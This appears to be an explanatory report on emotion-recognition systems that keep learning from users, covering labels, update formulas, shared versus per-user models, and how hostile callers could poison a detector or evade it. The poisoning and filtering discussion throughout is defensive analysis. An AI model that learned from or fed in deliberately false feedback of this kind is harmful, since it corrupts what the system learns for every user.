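# Emotion-recognition systems that learn from their users, and the risk of learning from hostile ones

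## How an emotion-recognition system works and how users' data can change it

An emotion-recognition system is software that assigns an emotion, or a score such as pleasantness, to a person's voice, face, text or body signals. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists driver monitoring, pain assessment, teaching, advertising and security among its uses, and researchers have worked on call-centre recordings for decades. Each system is built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. To train the model, developers feed it examples, such as recordings or pictures, that someone has labelled with an emotion, and adjust the parameters until the model's output mostly matches the labels.

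An emotion-recognition model is usually trained once on a large collection of data and then applied without further training. Churamani (2020), in *Continual Learning for Affective Computing*, described this as the normal development cycle and objected that it leaves the model unable to adjust to how a particular person shows emotion. Some systems therefore keep learning from the people who use them. When the model updates as data arrive, this is called online learning. A user who lies, provokes or cheats can then change what the system learns, and if all users share one model, the change affects all of them.

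### From a voice or a face to a label

A phone company's support line might use software that scores each caller's anger from 0 to 1 every few seconds and transfers the call to a senior agent when the score passes a threshold. This technology is ordinary. *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition in Real-life Customer Service Call Center Conversations* (2023) describes a system that produces continuous emotion scores from real customer calls. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger (2021) trained a network to separate anger from neutral speech in a little over two hours of real emergency calls. It reached 76.9% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, compared with 50% for random guessing. The same design reached 81.1% on IEMOCAP, a widely used set of conversations between actors.

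Before scoring a recording, the system turns it into features, which are numbers that summarize its useful information. Engineers used to choose features such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate by hand. One compact standard set has 88 features, according to the thesis *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026). Newer systems use an encoder, a large network that has already learned general patterns from unlabelled speech. In *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), for example, Dong, Jia and Dang cut speech into windows of five or eight seconds, passed each window through an encoder called wav2vec 2.0, and fed the output to a small classifier. The classifier gives each emotion a probability, and the most probable emotion becomes the label.

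Text systems have gone through a similar change, from lists of emotional words to language models that represent each word in its context. For faces, the open-source toolkit in *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026) is a good example. It takes a cropped colour picture of a face, 256 pixels square, and returns probabilities for seven expressions (neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise), probabilities for 16 separate muscle movements such as "brow lowerer" and "lip corner puller", and two continuous scores. The scores are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Many speech systems also predict these scores, often with a third for dominance.

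Speech poses an added difficulty because the words and the tone can conflict. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) notes that encoders trained on speech paired with text tend to favor the literal meaning. The thesis on spoken language gives an example from Gemini 3, a Google model that has since had a successor. Six human annotators unanimously labelled a clip as fear, but the model labelled it as happiness and cited the speaker's bright, "smiling" voice. One clip doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that a model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong label.

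### What the label records

A "right" answer can mean different things, because a label can record the emotion an actor was told to portray, the emotion listeners perceived, or the emotion the speaker reports having felt. Researchers have treated each of these as the truth when evaluating models, but the three often differ.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compared acted and perceived labels on the same audio, an Italian collection of 6,902 acted clips, each with votes from five listeners. A single listener picked the intended emotion 66.4% of the time. Taking the most popular of the five votes raised the match to 79.1%, so voting resolves much of the disagreement between listeners but also hides it. On the 1,792 clips where all five listeners agreed, their choice always matched the intended emotion. When the winning emotion had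 only two of the five votes, without a tie, it matched less than half the time. Models trained on the winning vote were also less accurate where listeners disagreed, scoring 92% on test clips with unanimous votes and 48% on ties.

Much larger collections use only perceived labels. In the MSP-Podcast corpus, which *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) calls the largest speech emotion dataset, at least five paid workers rate each clip for arousal, valence and dominance on scales from 1 to 7, and the average becomes the label. The workers also choose an emotion category. A 2025 competition left clips without an agreed category out of its test set, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025), so its scores describe only the clips on which people agreed. The dissertation *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation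 Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) objects to choosing labels by vote and discarding disagreement, arguing that disagreement between raters is partly information about the emotion and only partly noise.

A model that matches observers' ratings may still fail to detect what the speaker feels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For arousal, their audio model scored 0.48 against outside observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Agreement with speakers on valence was somewhat better, at around 0.3 for most models. It rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something personally important, though a language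 model labelled which passages were important and the researchers checked only a tenth of its labels. The gap between observers and speakers was small on the IEMOCAP conversations, possibly because the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, much as an observer would.

The evidence closest to the phone company's problem comes from written chat. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people take customer-service problems to what they believed was an automated agent. A human operator typed the replies and in some conversations steered the customer toward a bad mood. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, three outside raters agreed moderately with one another, scoring 0.61 for emotions overall and 0.55 for anger. Their agreement with the customers' own reports was 0.21. Of the messages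 that either the customer or a rater marked as angry, both marked about 23%, one of the higher overlaps among the emotions. A voice gives raters more to go on than text, but El-Tawil and colleagues' result for arousal is not encouraging.

Faces are no more reliable as a guide to emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, estimated that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and added that they also scowl when they are not. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* covers 13 categories of emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial poses that were even moderately reliable and specific. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123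 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had strangers and several language models of the time label the same posts. The models did better than the strangers on most emotions, but neither group reached more than fair agreement with the writers.

When a system learns from its users, nobody can simply look up whether a label is false. Suppose a caller shouts for two minutes and then presses a button for "I was not angry". The caller may be lying, but the line may also have been bad, or the caller may always talk like that or may have been frightened about a bill. If a user labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, a developer can check the photograph, but there is no comparable record of what a caller felt. *Continual Learning for Affective Robotics* (Churamani, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) argues strongly for robots that learn from their users, yet lists the difficulty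 of getting true labels during an interaction among the main obstacles to its proposal.

### How a user's data get into the model

A correction button is only one way in. The table sets out the main routes, with the support line as the example.

| Route | On the support line | Who supplies the label | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | The caller or the agent marks a call "not angry" | The person who makes the correction | At once with online learning, otherwise at the next retraining |
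| Rating | The caller gives the call two stars | The caller, through a rule that turns stars into an emotion | As for corrections |
| Reaction taken as feedback | The caller hangs up after the transfer | A rule that the developers wrote in advance | Possibly within the same call |
| Pseudo-label | Nobody responds, and a high score counts as "angry" | The model itself | Usually at once |
| Stored recordings | This quarter's calls go into the next version | Hired raters, or whatever label was saved with the call | Weeks or months later |
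| Memory outside the model | A note on file: "this customer talks loudly" | Whoever or whatever writes the note | The next time the system looks the note up |

Ratings and reactions are easy to collect, but they measure something other than emotion. A caller who gives two stars may be calm and unhappy with the price, and one who hangs up may have lost the signal. *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021) used call-centre recordings that experts had labelled for customer satisfaction rather than emotion. Satisfaction is the more natural label for a business, but dissatisfaction is not the same as anger. The advantage of reactions is speed. Churamani, Kalkan and Gunes recommend feedback directly from the user because a robot then needs fewer interactions to learn.

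A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were a correct label. Users give no feedback, but they still affect what the model learns because it makes its predictions from their recordings. Some forms of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use from unlabelled inputs alone, use pseudo-labels, but they have generally given poor results on speech emotion so far.

Stored recordings are an easily overlooked way for users' data to change a system. Call centres commonly record and keep their calls, so a company can truthfully call its detector fixed while saving material to train the next version. Systems that learn continually may also store examples, because a network trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before. One remedy is to keep old examples and mix them in with the new ones. A false example stored for this purpose can keep affecting the network's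 training long after the call ends.

Unlike the other methods, memory outside the model leaves the parameters unchanged. The system looks up a note or an earlier example and uses it alongside the new input. A false note can do harm at the next call, but an engineer who finds it can delete it, which removes its direct influence.

Most of the other routes end in some version of the same calculation. In its simplest form, online learning applies this update after each new example:

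$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the features of the new call, $y$ for its label and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's prediction. The loss $L$ grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. Subtracting the gradient moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far. If the same call came in again after the update, its score would be closer to the label.

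It helps to look at one simple case. Suppose the last layer of the anger detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 for "angry" and 0 for "not angry". With the standard loss for this kind of classifier, the update becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(y - p)\,x$$

The size of the update depends on $y - p$, the gap between the label and the score. A false "not angry" label therefore changes the weights most when the detector had given the call a high anger score, and hardly changes them when the score was already low. The update also affects the scores of other calls. For another call with features $x'$, the sum behind the score shifts by $\eta\,(y - p)\,x \cdot x'$, which is large when the two sets of features are similar. So a false "not angry" label on one loud call mostly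 lowers the scores of other loud calls.

Each push is normally tiny. Dong and colleagues used a step size of 0.00001 for the gradient-based adaptation methods and batches of 32 recordings, so no single recording determined an update. The formula does not show whether many tiny pushes from a few determined people add up to anything serious, which has to be tested by experiment. An honest mistake and a deliberate lie with the same $x$ and $y$ have the same effect, because the formula does not include the reason for a wrong label.

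### Abuse, evasion, poisoning and drift

People use "trolling" an AI system to mean different things, which call for different remedies. A caller who screams obscenities at a support line whose emotion detector does not learn is committing abuse. The call may be miserable for the agent, but it does not change the detector's parameters.

A caller who fakes a furious voice to jump the queue for a senior agent fools the detector on that call. Security researchers call this evasion, and it works against both fixed and learning systems. Poisoning changes what a model learns by corrupting its training data or feedback. For example, a group of callers might repeatedly shout and mark every call "not angry" until the detector no longer flags shouting. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, also puts evasion and poisoning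 in separate classes. It adds a class for misuse, but only for systems that generate content.

Drift is a change over time in the incoming data or in the model's behaviour, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a price rise may bring in angrier callers, new phone software may make every voice sound thinner, or the company may open a branch in a region where people talk louder. These changes leave a fixed detector with outdated parameters. A detector that keeps learning will adjust to them, though it may adjust badly.

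These categories are harder to separate once calls are stored. The queue-jumper's feigned rage was evasion at the time of the call, but the recording may end up in next quarter's training data, where hired raters will probably label it "angry". That label correctly describes what listeners perceive, but not what the caller felt. The company therefore can't tell whether the recording corrupts its training data unless it has decided which of the two its labels are meant to describe.

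The phone company could run its detector in three ways. It could keep one shared model that learns from everyone, which gathers the most data but relies on honest callers outnumbering liars. It could adapt to each person separately, so that a caller's lies mainly spoil that caller's own scores, but it would then have very little data on anyone. Or it could keep the model fixed between reviewed updates, so that a false label does harm only if it gets past a reviewer, but old errors stay in place until the next release. The choice depends on how much damage a few hostile users can do, and whether anyone can tell them from sincere users who express themselves unusually. It also depends on whether ordinary approval, such as a good rating or a calmer voice, is safer to learn from than explicit labels, and whether the company would notice drift in time to undo it.

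## The case for one shared model that learns from everyone

If the phone company took this option, it would train a single anger detector on every call. The strongest advocates of this approach build chatbots, not emotion detectors. Many have worked with Jason Weston at Meta, whose group has argued since 2019 that deployed systems should learn from their users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that "future models must learn from natural human interaction."

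Experiments by the group and others who share its view used conversations, documents and a card game. None tested emotion recognition, so they apply to the support line only by analogy.

### Why learn from real users

Developers usually train on data from people paid to produce it, who may not behave like customers. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, measured the difference with a free online game in which players acted out fantasy characters in conversation with a chatbot. They compared the lines typed by some 13,000 players with lines that crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, had written for the same fantasy world. The players used "smiles" 12.9 times as often, "stab" 8.5 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often. The crowdworkers wrote more about fields and harvests. The researchers concluded that players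 were looking for excitement, while crowdworkers were more even-keeled. If paid speakers also express emotion differently from real callers, a detector trained on them will start out with an inaccurate model of how angry callers sound.

The players' lines also cost about a fifth as much each as crowdsourced ones, because the team paid only for advertising. The chatbot also learned more about talking to players from each of these lines than from a crowdsourced one. With equal numbers of examples, a model trained on players' lines picked a player's real next line out of 20 candidates 83.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for one trained on crowdworkers' lines. Reaching 80.6% cost more than eight times as much with crowdworkers' lines as with players' lines.

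The support line would get only part of this saving. In the game, a player's line was the correct answer, because the chatbot also had to learn to talk like a character. The phone company would get its recordings almost free but would still need someone to label which callers were angry.

Data collected during use also stay current. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected in *BlenderBot 3* that what paid workers write depends largely on their instructions, while the wishes of real users keep changing. For the phone company, fresh recordings would help the detector keep up with drift, such as angrier calls after a price rise. If a fixed detector mistakes a regional accent for anger, it will keep misjudging callers from that region until the company replaces it.

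### From the self-feeding chatbot to BlenderBot 3

The usual method is to deploy a model, collect conversations and feedback, filter out the data developers don't trust, retrain the model on the rest, deploy the new version and repeat.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described an early form, the "self-feeding chatbot". It estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, the user's message became an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If not, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said. The researchers collected 60,000 examples of each kind. When the chatbot had 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding the new ones raised its accuracy at picking the right reply among 20 candidates from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it had 131,000, accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training on the chatbot's own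 replies made it worse, even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have pleased the user. The users were crowdworkers, so the study could not show how well the method would work with the public.

BlenderBot 3 was a much larger attempt. Meta put this chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could rate any of its messages thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which users could answer in their own words. Users could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

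The version Meta released had not yet learned from any of these users. Its developers had trained it on feedback from crowdworkers, who marked which step had gone wrong, such as the web search, and wrote a better one. In an experiment with a smaller, earlier model, such corrections raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 42.0%, while good-or-bad ratings raised it to 37.8% at best. A support line's system might likewise learn more from an agent who notes that the caller was shouting over traffic than from one who only marks its answer wrong.

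The developers called this continual learning, but they planned to retrain in large batches and never updated the model during use, so it was not online learning. This gave them time to inspect the data before each release. In that respect the loop resembles a fixed model with frequent updates, except that users supply much of the training data.

### What BlenderBot 3's users taught it

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) built the successor, BlenderBot 3x, from about 227,000 of the public conversations (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages, so the researchers trained a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a reply good, to score the rest.

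A reward model trained on about 94,000 user ratings matched crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings raised that to 88.8%, and combining the two sets raised it to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker ratings, because crowdworkers also supplied the verdicts used as the test. Even so, about a quarter as many paid labels produced a better result, which weakens the argument that labels from users are good value.

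The researchers then compared ways to train a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot on the conversations. When a reply counted as bad, they used a training method that makes the chatbot less likely to produce it again.

| What the researchers added to training | Replies that the reward model scored as good |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 83.3% |
| Everything that users typed | 79.0% |
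| Everything that the chatbot had replied | 84.2% |
| Replies with the users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| Replies scored by a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| Replies scored by a reward model trained on users' and crowdworkers' ratings and safety data | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% |

Adding all the data helped little or made the chatbot worse. Most of the gain came from using ratings to train a judge, which then sorted the data. The same judge produced the scores in this table, so the highest scores partly reflect that the chatbot had learned to give answers the judge scores highly.

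Crowdworkers then judged the full-size model. They rated 85.3% of the original's replies as good, rising to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over three rounds of training. The later rounds repeated only part of the loop, reusing the same logged conversations and adding the newest model's own replies, scored by the reward model. When Meta put the final version on the website, users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. These changes are encouraging, but the sample was only 957 conversations, and complaints about nonsense rose slightly.

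The result closest to emotion recognition comes from the filter that checked messages for unsafe content, which, like an anger detector, labels what someone has said. Xu and colleagues tested the old filter on messages from the public website, using a score that reaches 100 when a filter catches every unsafe message without false alarms. It scored 51, then 98 after they retrained it on labelled messages from the website.

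This is good evidence that a system in use can repeat errors that its original tests did not reveal. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the old filter had been running on the website, so the unsafe replies that got through were ones it had missed. Retraining also lowered the score on one older test from 86 to 79. The labels came from crowdworkers rather than users. A phone company could do the same by paying people to label a sample of its own call recordings.

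### Learning from feedback during the task

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, collected feedback while the system was still acting, whereas BlenderBot 3's users rated messages after reading them. In their game, a person and a software agent move around a 3D world and collect matching cards for a shared score. The person types instructions, such as which card to fetch, and can press a button to approve or disapprove at any moment while the agent carries them out.

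The difficulty is working out which action a button press refers to. Let each press $f_j$ be $+1$ for approval or $-1$ for disapproval, let $s_j$ be the time of the press and $t_i$ the time when action $i$ begins. The reward for action $i$ is

$$r_i = \operatorname{sign} \sum_{j:\; t_i < s_j - d \,\le\, t_{i+1}} f_j$$

The delay $d$, set at 0.2 seconds, allows for human reaction time. Each action's reward is decided by the majority of the presses people made while it was happening. About 63% of actions received a reward this way. Because people often wait to see where the agent is heading, the researchers also passed rewards back up to eight steps to earlier actions that had none, which raised the share to 82%. In a hand-checked sample, about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

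Training then makes approved actions more probable and disapproved ones less so. In the notation of the earlier update rule, each example contributes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\, c\, r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the action. The factor $c$ is never more than 1. It shrinks when the current model has become less likely to take the action than the version that originally took it, so a mistake that the agent has mostly stopped making has less and less influence.

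The researchers started from recordings of people playing together and ran 11 rounds of play, retraining the agent after each one on all the data so far. Over 46,573 instructions, the share it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The gains averaged about 1.5 points per retraining, but they were uneven and levelled off after the sixth round. In a shorter experiment with the same method, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 80.3% over the first two retrainings and by only 0.7 points in the third.

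Some of the improvement came from people learning to work with the agent. To measure this, Suhr and Artzi ran the first version again alongside the last, without telling players which one they had. The first version now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so players' adaptation explained roughly a fifth of the total gain. Any company that reports a rising score from a learning system should make the same check, because callers may also learn how to speak to a machine.

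An agent that learned from both positive and negative feedback reached 81.0% in the fourth round, compared with 76.8% for one that learned only from positive feedback. Feedback also helped an agent that started with about a quarter of the initial data, which rose from 34.8% to 64.2% over five rounds. But the first players used that agent before it had improved, and they rated only 2% of their games with it positively.

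This is the clearest demonstration that repeated live feedback can improve a system, but the conditions favored accurate feedback. The players were crowdworkers who had passed a quiz, and they scored higher when the agent performed better. They could also see whether it had picked up the wrong card. A caller who wants to speak to a senior staff member has a reason to mark a calm call as angry, and nobody can check whether the caller was really angry.

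A support line would at least not need callers to name their emotion. Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, trained a system to sort documents into 219 categories and then told it only whether each answer was right or wrong. Its accuracy score rose from 86.5 to 91.6 out of 100, almost the 91.9 it reached when given the correct categories. But the researchers generated the feedback from the correct answers, so their simulated users never erred or lied. Training also required far more judgements per document than a caller would give about a call.

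### Recent work on live conversations

Newer methods look for feedback in users' next messages, so nobody has to press a button. Jin and colleagues studied more than a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of user messages, the user tried again with a clarification or complaint, while only 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers had a smaller model rewrite the unsatisfactory replies using these complaints and trained it to prefer the rewrites.

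They also compared training on data from 1,268 users with training on the same amount of data from ten. The larger group produced the better model, which is the most direct support here for pooling everyone's data. However, the model also received a summary of each user's preferences, so it was not purely shared. The experiment used old logs, and although the researchers expect "major gains" from a model that keeps updating in use, they did not test one.

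The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs no separate judge. After the user responds, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write each piece of its earlier reply if it had already known the response:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x,\, o,\, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the reply, $y_{<i}$ the pieces before it, $x$ the conversation up to that point and $o$ the user's next message. Training makes a piece more likely in future when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If the user asks for a more formal email, words like "Hey" get large negative values. If the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero.

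Training on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of feedback raised one model's win rate on a standard test of reply quality from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on 14,000 conversations chosen at random raised it to 50.7%, but the model's score for maths and coding fell slightly. A model can therefore learn something from unsorted conversations, but the gains were modest.

Nothing in this research shows that a commercial emotion-recognition product trains on its users' interactions, or that one would improve by doing so. Churamani, Kalkan and Gunes argued for emotion-reading robots that learn this way, but their argument is not evidence from a public trial. The evidence is therefore thin for the phone company, though fairly good for chatbots.

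### Hostile users as a filtering problem

Some users lie or provoke, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay. Weston's group responds that developers should filter out bad data and keep learning from the rest. The BlenderBot 3 team planned to judge users by their whole record, after results on a companion benchmark called SafetyMix suggested that this worked better than judging each message alone. When Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3's successor, they discarded approved replies from conversations with users who had produced unsafe messages.

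The group also sees hostile conversations as useful. A chatbot must behave well when someone tries to provoke it, and developers can learn how people do that from real attempts. Jin and colleagues write that attempts to get around a model's safeguards "require careful handling, but also offer valuable information."

Even abusive users may give honest feedback. Xu and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which their safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. When users in these conversations disliked a reply, crowdworkers were much less likely to call it good. The users' likes were less informative, as crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies users liked and 76.6% of those users left unrated. This is a reason for a support line not to throw out a caller's correction merely because the caller swore.

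Filtering accounted for most of the gain in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Learning from complaints raised the model's win rate by 23.4 points when a reward model screened the rewrites, but by only 2.5 points without screening. Kleine Buening and colleagues achieved smaller gains without a judge, but they acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals."

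A filter needs a trusted standard, which for BlenderBot 3x came largely from paid raters. Raters can tell fairly well whether a chatbot's reply makes sense, but they are much worse at telling what a customer feels, as Labat, Demeester and Hoste found with customer-service chats. If the phone company filtered corrections by comparing them with raters' labels, it would reject many lies. It would also reject a truthful "I was not angry" from a caller who always talks loudly, although only callers can supply that kind of correction.

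## The case for adapting to each person separately

A per-user model is a model, or part of one, adjusted to a single person. It could learn how a naturally loud caller normally sounds and assess later calls against that baseline.

Churamani argues that a system should start with a limited general understanding and then learn each user's habits, while still learning what holds for everyone. Churamani and colleagues recommend beginning with a few introductory sessions in neutral situations, so that the system learns how the person normally behaves and can look for departures from that. On the support line, the same volume might then count as shouting from one caller and normal speech from another.

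Accuracy is one argument for adapting to each person separately. In 2023, Ferdinan and Kocoń added a second, security, in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*. If a model's training data identifies who supplied each label, deliberately false labels may mainly distort predictions for the person who supplied them.

### Learning one caller without forgetting the rest

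Continuing to train the general model on one caller's recordings is the obvious way to personalise a detector, but it can make the model lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gradient-based training relies on examples arriving in a random mix, but a caller's recordings arrive in runs of the same emotion. If someone phones calmly twenty times, each update shifts weights that the detector also needs for recognising anger, and there are no angry calls to correct the shift.

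Churamani and colleagues describe several remedies besides storing old examples. Developers can freeze the parameters that matter for old skills, or penalise changes to them. They can train a second model to produce imitations of old examples, which saves storage but becomes harder as the variety of examples grows. They can also add new units to the network for new material instead of overwriting the old ones.

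CLIFER, a facial-expression system that Churamani built with Hatice Gunes, combines several of these ideas. Its episodic memory learns fast and stores a prototype, or typical pattern, of the input it has just received. Its semantic memory keeps a more compact summary of each expression and adds a unit only when its existing units misclassify a picture. CLIFER periodically replays patterns from the episodic memory to both memories. It also generates and trains on pictures of the person's face showing anger, happiness, fear, sadness, surprise and a neutral expression.

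Churamani trained and tested CLIFER separately for each person in three collections of facial recordings. The results are F1 scores, which are 1 when a system makes no errors and fall when it misses an expression or reports one that isn't there. On RAVDESS, a collection of performances by professional actors, the episodic memory scored 0.98 and the semantic memory 0.75. On BAUM-1, which contains spontaneous expressions, they scored 0.87 and 0.51. The episodic memory did much better on both, so much of CLIFER's success may come from remembering particular pictures of a person. The tests included only people with examples of all six expressions.

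CLIFER performed best on average when it learned a person's neutral face first, possibly because the other expressions were then easier to tell apart from it. A support line can't arrange to hear callers in a neutral mood first, because people tend to phone when something has gone wrong.

None of the CLIFER tests included false labels, but the design suggests how they might affect it. The semantic memory grows when its prediction disagrees with the label, so a false label on a familiar expression may cause CLIFER to add a unit for that label. The old units would survive, which is better than overwriting them, but the new unit would compete with them on similar pictures.

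A more recent paper, *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (Geoffroy, Maumy and Prevost, 2025), limits forgetting by giving each expression its own model, a set of bell-shaped distributions over facial features. A new picture gets the label whose distributions fit it best. Learning "happily surprised" doesn't change the model of "happy", and the system needs no stored photographs, which take up memory and raise privacy concerns. Geoffroy and colleagues added new expressions rather than new people, so their work solves only part of the problem that Churamani describes.

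One of their comparisons shows why having little data is a problem. When they let the distributions take any shape, the model classified all its training pictures correctly but only 37% of new ones. A simpler version, which ignored correlations between features, got 61% of the training pictures and 59% of the new ones right. The collection they used has 5,060 images of 230 people. A phone company would have far less data from any one caller, so its per-user models would have to be simple, with only a few adjustable values.

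### Adjusting to a voice without labels

Most callers will never correct the detector, but test-time adaptation can work from their recordings alone. Dong and colleagues compared 11 such methods from three families on speech emotion recognition.

Entropy minimisation makes the model more confident. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible emotions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

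Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives emotion $c$, and $C$ is the number of emotions. Suppose a model gives anger 45%, fear 40%, sadness 10% and neutral 5%. The entropy is 1.11. If the model gave anger 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be 0.17. The method adjusts selected parameters to lower the entropy, which here would usually widen anger's lead over fear.

Pseudo-labelling methods typically run two copies of the model, to keep errors from feeding on themselves too quickly. An anchor copy with parameters $\theta_a$ supplies the labels, and a main copy with parameters $\theta_m$ learns to match them. After each update the anchor moves a little toward the main copy:

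$$\theta_a \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_a + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_m$$

The value $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the anchor moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each update moves the anchor 1% of the remaining distance toward the main copy. A brief disturbance hardly affects it, but if the main copy shifts and stays shifted, the anchor will have covered about 63% of the distance after 100 updates. A moving average therefore protects better against one strange call than against someone who phones every day.

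The remaining methods make no gradient updates. T3A averages the features of the recordings that the model classified most confidently for each emotion, and uses these averages as new reference points for classifying speech. LAME leaves the model's parameters unchanged and corrects its predictions so that similar recordings in a batch receive similar labels, while keeping the predictions close to the original output. FOA adds a few adjustable values to the input and searches for settings that make the model more confident and bring the average and spread of its internal features closer to those of the training data.

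Dong and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks. For personalisation, they trained a model on some speakers and adapted it to different speakers. They also adapted a model from scripted to improvised speech, and from one dataset to another. They used IEMOCAP and the speech in RAVDESS, where 24 actors say two fixed sentences in different emotions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the methods.

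| Method | New speakers, IEMOCAP | New speakers, RAVDESS | Scripted to improvised | IEMOCAP to RAVDESS | RAVDESS to IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Tent (entropy) | 66.6 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 37.4 | 50.0 |
| DSUTA (entropy) | 66.6 | 70.8 | 46.1 | 30.5 | 50.1 |
| CoTTA (pseudo-labels) | 66.7 | 69.6 | 51.1 | 32.7 | 50.0 |
| T3A (no gradients) | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.1 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
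| LAME (no gradients) | 67.2 | 70.4 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 49.6 |
| FOA (no gradients) | 67.6 | 73.8 | 51.3 | 40.9 | 49.4 |

The gains in personalisation, which matter most for this argument, were very small. FOA, the best method, added half a percentage point of accuracy on IEMOCAP, or about 28 more correct answers across 5,531 clips. On RAVDESS it added 1.3 points, or roughly three more correct answers across the 240 or so clips from the four actors, out of 24, used in the test. Several methods did not change accuracy at all.

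Adapting to a different collection produced larger changes in both directions. T3A raised accuracy on RAVDESS from 37.8% to 43.8%, while LAME lowered it to 28.7%. The original model was wrong about most of these clips. T3A avoided much of the noise by using only the most confident predictions, whereas LAME made the predictions for neighbouring clips agree and probably spread the errors. Without labels to check against, nobody would know in advance which outcome to expect for a new caller.

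The ambiguity of emotion helps explain why entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling did poorly. Both assume that each recording has one true label and that the model's confidence in it should increase. This often works for photographs of objects, where blur or bad lighting causes much of the uncertainty. But if a caller is both frightened and angry about a bill, the best answer may be an even split between fear and anger. Entropy minimisation pushes the model away from that answer and toward whichever emotion is slightly ahead. Dong and colleagues note that the methods without gradients partly share the assumption of one true label, but some of them also use information that doesn't depend on choosing a single label, such as the average features of the training data.

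Adapting to each caller separately is also difficult in practice. The main experiments used batches of 32 recordings, and entropy methods could become unreliable when they had only one at a time. With five-second windows, filling a batch takes 160 seconds of a caller's speech, and the caller may hang up before then. The company could fill batches faster by mixing callers, but then one caller's recordings would affect how the system treats another's.

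### One recording at a time

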